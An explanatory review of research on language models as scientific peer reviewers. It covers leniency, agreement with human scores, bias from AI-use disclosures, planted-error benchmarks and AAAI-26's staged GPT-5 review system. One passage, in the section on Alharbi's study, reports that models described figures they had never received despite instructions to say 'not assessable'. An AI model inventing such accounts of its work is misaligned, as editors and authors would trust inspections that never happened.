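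Fichtl and colleagues found that GPT-5, Llama 4 and Qwen3-VL all scored papers higher than human reviewers did, but only GPT-5 ranked them similarly. On 50 original ICLR 2026 submissions, human reviewers averaged 4.3, GPT-5 averaged 6.8, and the open-weight models Llama 4 and Qwen3-VL both averaged 7.9. GPT-5's rank correlation with the average human scores was 0.60, compared with −0.02 for Llama 4 and 0.09 for Qwen3-VL, neither distinguishable from zero. Human reviewers scored the accepted papers 1.53 points higher than the rejected ones. GPT-5's gap was 0.87 points, while Llama 4 rated the rejected papers very slightly higher. Subtracting 2.5 points would correct most of the error in GPT-5's scores, but no such correction exists for Llama 4.

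The three-model comparison of August 2026 by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez looked at finer differences. Their 300 ICLR 2026 papers were divided equally between rejected papers, papers accepted as posters and papers accepted for talks ("orals"), matched by topic. The median ratings were:

| | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, averaged per paper | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
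| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers significantly higher than rejected ones. None distinguished posters from orals, though the human scores clearly did. Human reviewers also used both ends of the scale, 0 and 10, which no model did.

The human reviewers had two advantages in this comparison. Area chairs read their scores before choosing the orals, so the scores influenced the categories they were then used to predict. Each paper's human score was also an average of several people's ratings, so it could take values such as 5.33 or 6.5, while each model gave one rating on a scale with two-point steps. Averaging several runs of a model might have revealed differences that were lost to rounding in a single run. The models also had an advantage if they received the accepted papers in revised form, which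 seems likely.

### Six AI reviewers on 150 submissions to ICLR 2027

*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls et al., 2026) reports a larger test of how much the choice of model matters. It used 150 submissions to ICLR 2027, which requires every paper to include a section on how its authors used AI. The researchers replaced the text of this section and left the rest of each paper unchanged to see whether the section affects the rating.

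Five of the six reviewers were language models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The sixth, Jev, is a "decision model", which returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Jev received each paper's text up to the references, and the language models received the PDF. All six answered a version of the ICLR form with six ratings from 0 (strong reject) to 10 (strong accept). The language models ran at low reasoning effort, giving only the ratings in one setting and writing a review first in another. Each reviewer rated every version assigned to it twice. This produced 23,652 reviews, which cost about six cents each.

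The first two columns of figures below are for papers stating that their authors had used no generative AI. The other two show how the average rating changed when the statement was different. All figures for the language models are from the ratings-only setting.

| Reviewer | Average rating | Rated weak accept or higher | AI agent ran the experiments | AI did all the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | 8.43 | 99% | −0.11 | −2.42 |
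| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.08 | 96% | −0.14 | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.73 | 99% | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.60 | 80% | −0.48 | −0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.29 | 17% | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.95 | 7% | −0.13 | −0.45 |

The same papers averaged close to "accept" with Jev and "borderline reject" with Haiku. The models also ranked the papers differently, with rank correlations between models ranging from 0.15 to 0.66, so a conference could not remove the disagreement by using ranks instead of scores. Suppose two reviewers each choose the best 27.4% of the papers, ICLR's acceptance rate in 2026. If their ratings follow normal distributions without ties, they share about a third of their choices at a correlation of 0.15 and about 60% at 0.66, compared with 27% by chance. Real ratings on a six-level form have many ties, which lower the correlation further, so some of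 the disagreement may come from the form.

Random variation between runs explains only some of it. Jev and Sonnet, asked for ratings alone, changed their overall rating of a paper in 5% and 6% of cases when they reviewed it again. For the other reviewers and settings, the rating changed in 10% to 38% of cases. The average difference between two reviews of the same paper was 0.14 points for Jev and between 0.12 and 0.81 points for the language models.

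The papers were still under review at ICLR during the experiment, so it is almost impossible for a model to have had access to the outcome. The study therefore also has no human scores and can't show which of the six was closest to them.

### Changing only the AI-use statement

Statements reporting AI help with writing, code or research did not change ratings significantly. The average rating differed from the no-AI version by between −0.07 and +0.13 points. The agent statement said that AI tools had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text, while the authors reviewed each step. Jev, Sonnet and Argon gave significantly lower ratings when they saw this statement. A statement that AI had done everything, including developing the ideas, lowered every reviewer's ratings. Flash's ratings fell by 4.12 points when it gave a rating alone and by 0.51 points when it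 wrote a review first.

Leysen and colleagues argue that doubts about experiments run by an AI agent, even if reasonable, should lead a reviewer to examine the evidence more closely, whereas these models had no code or data to check and just lowered their scores. The researchers tested only one wording for each level of AI use, so their results don't show which words caused the drop. Their statement describing an AI agent's work was also blunter than most real statements about AI use, although 24 of the 159 real ones they classified described AI doing research largely on its own.

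Even a drop of 0.1 or 0.2 points can matter when only one author makes the disclosure, though an equal drop for every paper would leave the ranking unchanged. The researchers simulated a conference in which a single AI reviewer rates all 150 papers and the top 27.4% are accepted. They then added the agent statement to one accepted paper at a time. Because a second review can lead to rejection even when the text is unchanged, they subtracted the rejections that re-reviewing alone would cause. After this correction, the statement raised the rejection rate among accepted papers by 13 percentage points for Jev, 16 for Argon and 18 for Sonnet, with all three giving ratings alone.

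The result also depends on whether the conference uses Jev's single most likely rating or an average weighted by its probabilities. On the weighted average, the agent statement lowered 144 of the 150 papers, by 0.44 points on average, and the additional rejections came to 77 percentage points, compared with 13 on the most likely rating. The weighted average took 111 different values, compared with at most six for the most likely rating, so it preserved more of the papers' order but also the bias from the statement. With so many values, many papers sat just above the cut-off, and a small drop was enough to push them below it.

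### Are language models lenient?

Many studies have found that LLM reviewers are lenient, and four of the six in the ICLR 2027 experiment were. Jev, Flash, Pro and Argon rated between 80% and 99% of the papers weak accept or higher, while ICLR had accepted 27.4% the year before. The two Claude models were stricter than the conference, with Haiku recommending 7% of the papers and Sonnet 17%. Their average scores of 3.95 and 4.29 were close to the 4.3 that human reviewers gave in Fichtl and colleagues' sample from ICLR 2026, though the papers and the form were different.

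The August comparison supports the same conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored papers too high in all three categories. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored orals lower than human reviewers did, but their scores for rejected papers and posters did not differ significantly from the human scores. A model's maker may therefore predict its leniency better than the fact that it is a language model, at least for now.

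A model's leniency also depends on the task. Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o, the model that had given the 6s and 7s, the human reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers and asked it to accept or reject each paper as an area chair would. It accepted 44, all of them among the 107 that the real area chairs had accepted. GPT-4o-mini had been similarly severe two years earlier, when it rejected nearly every paper in the test for *The AI Scientist*.

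Whether the scores are lenient therefore depends on the particular combination of model, form and task. A reader needs to know how the same model scores ordinary rejected papers with the same prompt before taking a 6 as encouragement.

### A correlation of 0.15, or agreement as good as between humans

Two studies seem to contradict each other on whether models and people rank papers in the same order. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, report a correlation of 0.15 between model and human scores. Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask the Model*, conclude that GPT-5 Pro agrees with expert evaluators about as well as the evaluators agree with one another. The papers in the second study came from The Unjournal, a platform that pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science. Both studies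 gave the models the PDF.

| | Baumann and colleagues | Klotzbücher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 60 ICLR 2026 submissions | 45 social-science working papers |
| Models | GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pooled | GPT-5 Pro |
| Rating scale | 1 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
| Human score used | One reviewer at a time | Average of 1.9 evaluators |
| Model with humans | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| One human with another | 0.14 | 0.43 |

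Most of the contradiction comes from differences in how much the human reviewers agreed with each other, shown in the last row. At ICLR they barely agreed, so a model's agreement of 0.15 with them is also "as good as between humans". The evaluators at The Unjournal agreed much better, so a model could agree with them more closely.

Averaging explains another part of the gap. Individual quirks partly cancel out in an average, so a model correlates better with the mean of several people than with one person. If *r₁* is the model's correlation with a single human and *h* is the correlation between two humans, its expected correlation with the average of *k* humans is

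*rₖ* = *r₁* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*h*))

Klotzbücher and colleagues used this relation in reverse and found that their 0.52 corresponds to 0.44 against a single evaluator, which is the fair number to compare with 0.43. At ICLR, GPT-5.1 on its own had a correlation of 0.26 with individual reviewers, and the scores of two reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of 0.18 across the whole conference. By the same relation, GPT-5.1 should reach about 0.42 against an average of four reviewers. DeepSeek's best prompt on the ICLR 2024 papers had a correlation of 0.423 with averaged human scores.

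Pooling the two models also lowered the correlation with human reviewers. The pooled correlation was 0.15, below the average of the separate correlations, which were 0.26 for GPT-5.1 and 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is probably because GPT-5.1 gave higher scores, averaging 7.3 compared with Claude's 6.1, so mixing them added variation unrelated to the papers. The separate correlations are more useful for choosing a reviewer, since no model in the study had a correlation of 0.15.

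Results also depend on when the scores were recorded. Baumann and colleagues used human scores from before the authors' replies. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that, excluding withdrawn papers, the scores from two reviews of the same ICLR 2025 paper correlated at 0.15 before the replies and discussion and at 0.33 afterwards. Final scores are therefore an easier target for a model. They are not necessarily better, because reviewers may have moved their scores closer together without learning anything new about the paper.

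Noise in human scores will limit future tests even more. For ICLR 2027, Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that two reviewers' first-round scores for the same paper correlate at 0.19, and the average paper had about three reviews. Even a perfect judge could then expect a correlation of at most about 0.64 with the average of those reviewers' scores.

The two studies also used different prompts and models, and nobody has separated their effects. Baumann and colleagues told the models that they were the best reviewers in the world and that only the best papers get in, but GPT-5.1 still gave an average score of 7.3, compared with 4.3 from humans. Klotzbücher and colleagues asked the models to summarize the paper's problems and then give percentile ratings on seven criteria, with an uncertainty range for each rating. GPT-5 Pro is also a more expensive model that reasons at length, and in their tests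 the reasoning models did better than the lightweight ones.

Contamination is a bigger worry for the social-science papers. Many had been public for years, some had well-known authors, and The Unjournal publishes its evaluations. The researchers told GPT-5 Pro to ignore any prior knowledge about a paper's authors and history, but they could not check whether it did. The ICLR 2026 submissions were only a few months old when GPT-5.1 came out, so its training data was much less likely to include people's opinions of them.

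The claim of human-level agreement also depends on using rank correlation. The Pearson correlation, which takes the size of the differences into account, was 0.34 between GPT-5 Pro and the average evaluator, compared with 0.57 between two evaluators. GPT-5 Pro ranked the papers in a fairly similar order to the evaluators but scored the best and worst closer to the middle. With only 45 papers, a few extreme ratings could account for much of the gap between the two correlations.

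## Finding errors planted in papers

A model can give a paper a sensible score without checking anything in it. Planting errors in a paper directly tests whether a reviewer checks it, and researchers used this method on human reviewers long before language models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a 1998 study by Baxt and colleagues, who used a fictitious manuscript to evaluate reviewers, and a 2008 study by Schroter and colleagues of which errors reviewers detect. The team behind the AAAI-26 reviewing system built a planted-error benchmark called SPECS.

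In the invented paper about faster text generation, the planted error is the speed-up of 2.5 in the abstract, where the results table still has 2.25. The reviewer gets no hint about what changed, and a person or an AI judge then compares the review with the answer key. "The abstract gives 2.5, but the table gives 2.25" counts as a hit because it identifies both where the error is and what is wrong. "The efficiency claims need stronger support" is on the right topic but counts as a miss, because otherwise a review full of vague doubts would score well.

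Liu and Shah ran the first well-known test of a language model in *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), using 13 short computer-science papers on subjects from sorting to game theory, each with one planted technical error. GPT-4 found 7 of the 13 errors when asked to look for them, though with so few papers its true rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 77%. Zhuang and colleagues nonetheless took the result as a sign that models can match human experts. Xi, Rao and colleagues point out in *FLAWS* (2025) that GPT-4 did worse when asked to review the paper.

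Human reviewers do not set a high standard for finding planted errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which GPT-4 identified an inserted flaw that only one of 79 human reviews caught. Because this was a single flaw, the result is better evidence that reviewers easily miss errors than that GPT-4 was good at finding them.

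### 145 errors in ICLR submissions

Alharbi ran a much larger test on 165 submissions to ICLR 2026, planting 145 errors across 55 of them. A language model proposed the edits, and an automatic screen and a further check confirmed that a reviewer could detect each one. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large reviewed every paper with and without its figures. Both are open-weight models that were not among the most capable models when the study appeared. Alharbi also varied the authors' supposed affiliations, which made no difference to detection or scores.

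With an ordinary review prompt, the models detected 12.1% of the errors. They detected 22.2% when instructed to check the numbers in the abstract against the results, compare claims about figures with the images, and confirm that each reference to a figure or table matched its content.

| Detection rate | Ordinary prompt, text only | Ordinary prompt, with figures | Verification prompt, text only | Verification prompt, with figures |
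|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11% | 6% | 22% | 16% |
| Pixtral-Large | 18% | 14% | 25% | 25% |

The type of error mattered more than the prompt. These are the rates with the ordinary prompt, for text only and then with figures:

| Planted error | Example | Pixtral-Large | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | "Significantly outperforms", with p = 0.08 added | 67%, 71% | 28%, 17% |
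| Number that contradicts the results | Speed-up of 2.25 becomes 2.5 in the abstract | 36%, 20% | 1%, 3% |
| Reversed trend | Accuracy now "degrades" with depth | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The statistical error was probably the easiest to find because anyone who knows that researchers usually require p < 0.05 can spot it from a single sentence. To find a reversed trend, the model has to compare the sentence with a table or another passage, and neither model ever did so successfully. Pixtral-Large's lead over Qwen may be partly due to the study design, since Pixtral-Large also proposed the errors.

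The odds of detecting an error were about 1.5 times as high without figures as with them. Including figures also raised Qwen's scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points and Pixtral-Large's by 0.1 to 0.2. Nine of the planted errors could be identified only by looking at an image, such as a claim that a symmetric distribution was strongly skewed. Neither model reliably checked any of these nine against its figure. Alharbi did not test why the images had this effect.

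Half of the text-only reviews described figures the model had not received, although the form included an instruction to write "not assessable" in that case. Alharbi does not break this number down by model or prompt. An invented description can do more harm than a missing one, because an editor who reads it will assume that somebody looked at the figure.

Besides missing errors, the models barely distinguished weak papers from strong ones in their scores. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8, while both models, when given only the text, averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group.

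Since the models were weak by 2026 standards, the comparisons between prompts and error types are more useful than the overall rates. The study also ran the verification prompt only on papers with planted errors, so it can't show whether the extra detections came with extra false alarms.

### Errors that break a paper's main claim

Xi and colleagues wanted errors that invalidate a paper's argument, whereas a careful proofreader could find many of Alharbi's. They took papers accepted at ICML 2025, another large machine-learning conference, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 list each paper's main claims. For each claim, the same model rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held. A fresh copy of the model discarded errors that looked too easy. Another copy searched the altered paper, and the researchers removed any error it found. GPT-5 wrote 9,154 errors, of which 468 remained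 after all the steps. The benchmark has 713 errors from both models, one per altered paper.

Five models received the PDFs with instructions to find errors instead of writing a review. Each could return up to ten passages, ranked by importance. GPT-5 did best, listing the faulty passage for 39.1% of the papers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, at 19.8%. GPT-5's first choice was right only 9.0% of the time.

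These rates are low partly by design. In the last search before the PDFs were made, GPT-5 found 726 (53%) of the 1,358 remaining errors that it had written, and the researchers removed those 726. In the main test, it found 30.9% of its own errors that were left. The main test used a more lenient rule for counting a hit, but some of these finds probably reflect chance variation between runs, since a model may notice an error that it missed before.

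The 39.1% is also higher than it would be under Alharbi's rule, because a model only had to return the right passage, not explain what was wrong with it. GPT-5 typically returned nine passages, while Gemini returned four. When only the top three counted, the gap between them shrank, with GPT-5 at 19.2% and Gemini at 15.7%.

*Beyond Imitation* tests whether detection depends on how much an error matters. It uses 1,164 contradictions planted in 257 papers from five AI conferences. For each paper, a model built a network connecting the main claims to lesser claims, evidence and methods. A contradiction was rated more serious the fewer links separated the altered statement from a main claim. The systems wrote ordinary reviews, and a contradiction counted as found if at least one of a system's four reviews identified it.

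All the systems generally found fewer contradictions the further they were from the main claim. The researchers' own system, which uses Claude Sonnet 4 and reads the paper three times before writing the review, performed best. It found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next-best existing system.

Those existing systems all used GPT models, so the comparison mixed the effect of the design with the effect of the model. To separate the two, the researchers put Claude Sonnet 4 into the review pipeline that Liang and colleagues had built for GPT-4. Detection improved considerably, and the three-pass reading added another large gain. However, the researchers also removed the old pipeline's limit on paper length, so some of the first gain may come from reading the whole text rather than from using a better model.

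### What depends on the model and what on the request

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics preprints and 15 machine-learning preprints, all posted after the training cutoffs of the models they tested. The errors range from subtle to blatant and concern citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as a contradiction between abstract and body. Three models that were current in spring 2026 reviewed the papers under two prompts. One was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the other explained in detail, over 978 lines, what to check.

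| Detection rate | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, 978 lines | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, 978 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

With the one-sentence prompt, the gap between the best and worst models was about 50 percentage points in both fields. The 978-line prompt reduced it to 24 points in astrophysics and 30 in machine learning, because the weaker models improved most. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with the one-sentence prompt still found more errors than either of the other models with the long prompt. On the machine-learning papers, Claude with the long prompt found more errors than GPT-5.5 with the one-sentence prompt.

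Gemini's results show why a low detection rate is hard to interpret. The model could find half of the errors in the machine-learning papers, but it reported only a ninth of them when asked just for a referee report. A miss can mean that the model could not recognise the error, did not check for it, or noticed it and left it out. Leaving it out is sometimes reasonable, since the subtle errors in this test included typos and differences in the second decimal place, which many human referees would not mention either.

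Zubeldia and colleagues also had the models review copies without planted errors. The long prompt reduced GPT-5.5's definite criticisms of the clean machine-learning papers from 131 to 69, while raising its detection rate on the altered copies by 17 points. The instructions seem to have changed what the model looked for rather than making it criticize everything. They did not need to be long, since GPT-5.5 reached detection rates of 68.9% in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning with a concise version.

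The long prompt, which asks for verification, raised the share of clearly false criticisms on the clean machine-learning papers for all three models, to between 11.5% and 22.7%. In astrophysics, the share rose for Claude but fell for GPT-5.5. Criticisms of the mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems in the test, 30% of these criticisms were clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, so an author who receives one should redo the calculation before changing the paper.

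GPT-5.5 was better at finding errors that can be checked from the manuscript alone. With the one-sentence prompt, it caught 80.0% of the numerical errors and 73.8% of the mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers, but only 22.2% of the citation errors, many of which misreport what another paper found.

Training a model to imitate reviewers did not make it good at finding planted errors. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, detected 1.1% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 1.7% in machine learning, the field its training reviews came from. It received only the first 15 pages of each paper, but most of the machine-learning papers were shorter than that.

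The ranking of the model families was similar in psychology. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten papers and found that GPT-5.5 caught 71 with a high reasoning setting and 66 without it. Two versions of Claude Opus caught 59 and 52, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42. The reasoning setting had no consistent effect, since GPT-5.4 caught 56 errors with more reasoning and 60 with less. GPT-5.5 also made the most comments, between 51 and 70 per paper, but Litvak did not check how many were right. Running the same model again found no further errors, but the general-purpose models together caught 91.

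### Is "major revision" for a published article a false alarm?

In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four current models, two proprietary and two with open weights, review 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews (75.6%). Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw suited to the field in each article. The models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of these flaws. Hamroun concludes that the models object to sound papers and miss real faults.

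The second half of that conclusion is well supported, at least for the weaker models. A harsh recommendation on a published article is not enough to establish the first half. Acceptance shows that one group of editors and reviewers was satisfied, but another group might not have been. In the NeurIPS experiments, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, and it would be unreasonable to call all of those rejections false alarms. An article in *Nature* can also contain a serious fault that its reviewers missed.

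Most criticisms of supposedly clean papers are not wrong, either. In the astrophysics study by Zubeldia and colleagues, the judges called fewer than 9% of the criticisms from each of the stronger systems clearly false. Those papers were preprints, so they may have had more real faults than Hamroun's articles. But a true criticism does not always justify a major revision, and Hamroun's articles had already been through journal review.

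The disagreement between the models is stronger evidence against them. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 35 of the 200 articles (17.5%), and another did so for all 200, so they disagreed on at least 165. Even if every criticism from the harsher model was correct, its recommendation couldn't help an editor choose between articles, because it was the same for every one.

A recommendation of this kind is therefore poorly calibrated, and only checking each criticism can show whether the review also contains false alarms.

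### Clinical trial reports and the comparison with people

Most of these studies did not have human reviewers check the same altered papers. Brian and colleagues did, in a study posted in October 2026 on the medical preprint server medRxiv. They planted errors in clinical trial reports and compared how many human reviewers and AI models found, according to a blog post by the bioinformatician Heng Li (Li (2026), *Is AI review better than human review?*). The Polish news site Geekweek Interia reports that GPT and Claude models caught far more errors than the human reviewers and worked faster. Gomenyuk (2026), in the Russian science magazine *N + 1*, gives a result of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5.

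That is well above the rates in the other studies, and the model is newer than any that Zubeldia and colleagues or Litvak tested. The errors may also have been easier. Trial reports follow established rules on matters such as randomisation and blinding, so a reader can compare the text with a known standard. A result close to 100% also doesn't show how the model would do on harder errors. The models Litvak tested also found nearly everything in an early set of errors, so the benchmark needed subtler ones.

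Li accepts that models are good at spotting errors but objects that such a test has little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences. This is a fair objection to using the 99% as a measure of whole reviews, because a reviewer also has to judge whether the question matters and whether the experiments answer it. But Brian and colleagues tested something close to what a medical journal needs if it wants to check for methodological mistakes before publication.

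### How planted errors differ from real ones

The planted speed-up of 2.5 contradicts a table in the same paper, but many real mistakes create no such contradiction. For example, if the timing script accidentally skipped part of the work for the new method, the abstract and the table would contain the same wrong number.

Awkward wording can also make planted errors easier to find. For *Beyond Imitation*, people read 50 of the contradictions and judged that 34% did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences and 8% sounded obviously AI-written. A model might notice the awkward wording before it understands the error. Filtering can have the opposite effect. The errors left after filtering in the *FLAWS* benchmark are probably harder to find than many that authors make by accident.

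To test with real errors, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) used papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv, along with the stated reasons. The three-pass system from *Beyond Imitation* raised the stated problem for 16.1% of these papers, and either that problem or a similar one for 26.1%. By comparison, it had found more than 70% of the most serious planted contradictions.

Only part of this large drop reflects the difference between real and planted errors. Most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, while the planted errors were in AI papers. The explanations were also often vague. For one paper, the explanation was only that Lemma 9 had a flaw. The system flagged the proof of that lemma as doubtful, but the AI judge did not count this as an exact match.

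Omissions are harder for the method to handle. Litvak both changed and deleted information, and all seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the details of preregistration (a public plan made before the data are collected) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and kept the best one. A careful reviewer would ask about the missing information, but no model did. Alharbi requires that the paper still contain the evidence against each error, which excludes most omissions.

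Even a good set of planted errors can't show what share of real errors a model would catch, because nobody knows how common each kind is. Litvak spread the errors evenly over the categories of a 62-part list, and Zubeldia and colleagues planted almost equal numbers of their four types. The overall catch rate depends heavily on the mix. GPT-5.5 caught 80.0% of the numerical errors and 22.2% of the citation errors in astrophysics with the short prompt. At those rates, it would catch 51% of the two kinds combined if they were equally common, and 34% if citation errors were four times as common.

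## One prompt against a staged review with tools: the AAAI-26 conference

A model can miss an error because the prompt didn't ask about it, so a review system may do better if it asks about one aspect of the paper at a time. AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, tried this between August and November 2025. Each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received one AI-written review and at least two human reviews. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, call it the largest deployment to date. Biswas and colleagues, who built the system, report that it generated all the reviews in less than a day for under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

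The AI reviews were clearly labeled and contained no score or recommendation. Senior committee members, who recommended which papers should advance to a second phase, could read them immediately. According to AAAI's instructions, ordinary reviewers had to wait until the conference rejected the paper or, if it advanced, until the authors wrote their replies. By then they had submitted their own reports, so they could not have copied from the AI review, though they could still revise them.

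### Eight requests instead of one

The system first resampled the images in each PDF to a fixed resolution so that papers with large figures would fit within the 400,000 tokens that GPT-5 could process at once. A second model, olmOCR, then converted the PDF to text, with equations in LaTeX and table layouts preserved. GPT-5 received both versions at every stage because, in early tests with the PDF alone, it had misread notation and tables, which led to errors in its reviews.

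GPT-5 then went through the paper five times, with a different prompt each time:

| Stage | What GPT-5 had to examine | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Story | The problem, the claimed gap in earlier work, the main contribution and whether the evidence supports it | None |
| Presentation | Clarity, organisation and readability | None |
| Evaluations | Baselines, datasets, metrics, statistics and reproducibility | Python interpreter |
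| Correctness | Equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables | Python interpreter |
| Significance | Related published work, novelty and missing comparisons | Web search |

Each stage also received the prompts and findings of the stages before it. In the sixth request, GPT-5 combined the findings into a draft with a fixed structure. In the seventh, the self-critique, it checked the draft against the paper and flagged unsupported claims, factual problems and incomplete citations. In the eighth, it revised the draft into a final version to address those points.

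For the invented paper on faster text generation, GPT-5 could have used the Python interpreter to divide 90 by 40 or to check whether four changed answers can give p < 0.01. AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* explains that the system received only the anonymous PDF, so GPT-5 could not have rerun the timings. Web search mattered because GPT-5's training data ended in September 2024, more than ten months before reviewing began. With a search, GPT-5 could have found an earlier method that shares stored results between layers. However, the significance prompt told it to disregard preprints, so a rival method that had appeared only on arXiv would not have counted.

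The reviews contained almost no invented references. Biswas and colleagues ran the 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews through a commercial checking tool and examined by hand the ten it did not confirm. They found one mistake, a real paper listed under the wrong venue. They checked only whether the cited works exist, not whether they support what the reviews say about them.

Before release, the smaller model o4-mini screened every review for offensive language, signs of bias, missing sections and anything that revealed who the authors were. People read the reviews it flagged. But o4-mini did not have the papers, so it couldn't tell whether a criticism was wrong. Catching those errors depended on GPT-5's self-critique.

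### 783 faults in papers from the year before

To find out what the extra work achieved, Biswas and colleagues used their planted-error benchmark, SPECS, named after the initials of the five stages. They built it from 120 AAAI 2025 papers whose LaTeX source was on arXiv. A newer model, GPT-5.4, edited the source to introduce a fault in one of the five categories and explained why a reviewer should catch it. A fault in the evaluations category could be, for example, a missing baseline or a wrong interpretation of the data. They kept an edit if it matched the right place in the file and the paper still compiled.

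This produced 783 altered papers, each with one fault, or six to seven versions of each original. The procedure resembles that of Xi and colleagues, but SPECS also includes weak arguments and poor presentation and uses ordinary written reviews.

The full system and a model with a single review prompt each reviewed every altered paper. An AI judge counted a fault as found only if it could point to a sentence in the review that explicitly identified the fault. People checked 40 of the judge's decisions and agreed unanimously with 39.

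| Kind of fault | Number | Single prompt | Matching stage alone | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 61% | 64% |

The single prompt found 336 faults and the full system found 500. The single prompt did best on correctness, where a fault is often visible in one equation or table. It did worst on story and significance, where a reviewer has to check the paper's main argument against its evidence or other work. A single prompt therefore seems to miss faults in the reasoning that connects a paper's parts more often than faults within the parts.

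These rates are harder to interpret because not all the faults were worth reporting. Two people independently judged whether a peer review should mention each fault in a random sample of 35. Both accepted 22, both dismissed 9 as minor, and they disagreed about the other 4. Both accepted 5 of the 6 story faults and 6 of the 7 correctness faults, but only 3 of the 7 presentation faults and 3 of the 7 significance faults. A sensible reviewer might have noticed some of the presentation and significance faults and left them out, so the low rates in those rows partly reflect the benchmark. The sample is small, but the story and correctness rows look more trustworthy.

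The comparison between the two systems is less affected, since both were tested on the same 783 faults. It would still overstate the full system's advantage if part of its lead came from reporting trivial faults. SPECS also doesn't count false alarms, so it can't measure how many mistaken criticisms came with the 164 additional detections.

### Where the gain came from

The tools are the most visible difference between the two systems, but the full system also had separate stages, more specific prompts, a self-critique and much more computation. Biswas and colleagues did not test the stages without the tools, or the single prompt with them, so the benchmark can't separate their effects.

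The story row suggests that tools were not the main reason the staged review did better. The story stage had no tools and, because it came first, no earlier findings to build on. It was a single prompt that asked about the paper's argument instead of asking for a review, and it caught 67% of the story faults, compared with 35% for the single review prompt. The correctness stage had a Python interpreter, yet it beat the single review prompt by only 8 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.058). An interpreter may still help a great deal with the few errors that require a long calculation, but SPECS does not report those separately.

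The effect of web search is harder to assess. The significance stage, which used it, caught 53% of the faults in its category against 26% for the single prompt, but it too had a prompt written for this kind of fault. The search could also have found the published original of the altered paper, an advantage that a reviewer of a real submission would not have.

The number of prompts may matter less than the instructions they contain. When *Beyond Imitation* merged its system's three prompts into one, detection of planted contradictions fell by only about 3.5%. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-5.5 and competing models generally caught more errors when a single prompt explained what to check.

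*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by running the same models with one prompt and inside staged systems. One of these systems, OpenAIReview, reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary of its definitions and claims. On 24 papers with planted errors, GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors with one prompt and 71.6% inside OpenAIReview. Nearly all of the improvement was in errors in claims, reasoning and experiments. For small changes to formulas, the rate rose only from 45.8% to 47.3%. As at AAAI-26, staging helped most with faults that a reader can't see in a single line.

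Other staged systems did worse than one prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 31.0% of the errors with a single prompt and 20.7% inside a system called coarse, which assigns sections of the paper to separate copies of the model and then filters their comments. A commercial service, Reviewer3, caught 26.5%. Nguyen and colleagues think these two systems caught fewer errors because they report only the five to ten most important comments per paper. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 averaged 19 comments in another part of the study. Some of the benefit of a staged review may therefore come from writing more comments, and readers did complain about the length of AAAI's reviews.

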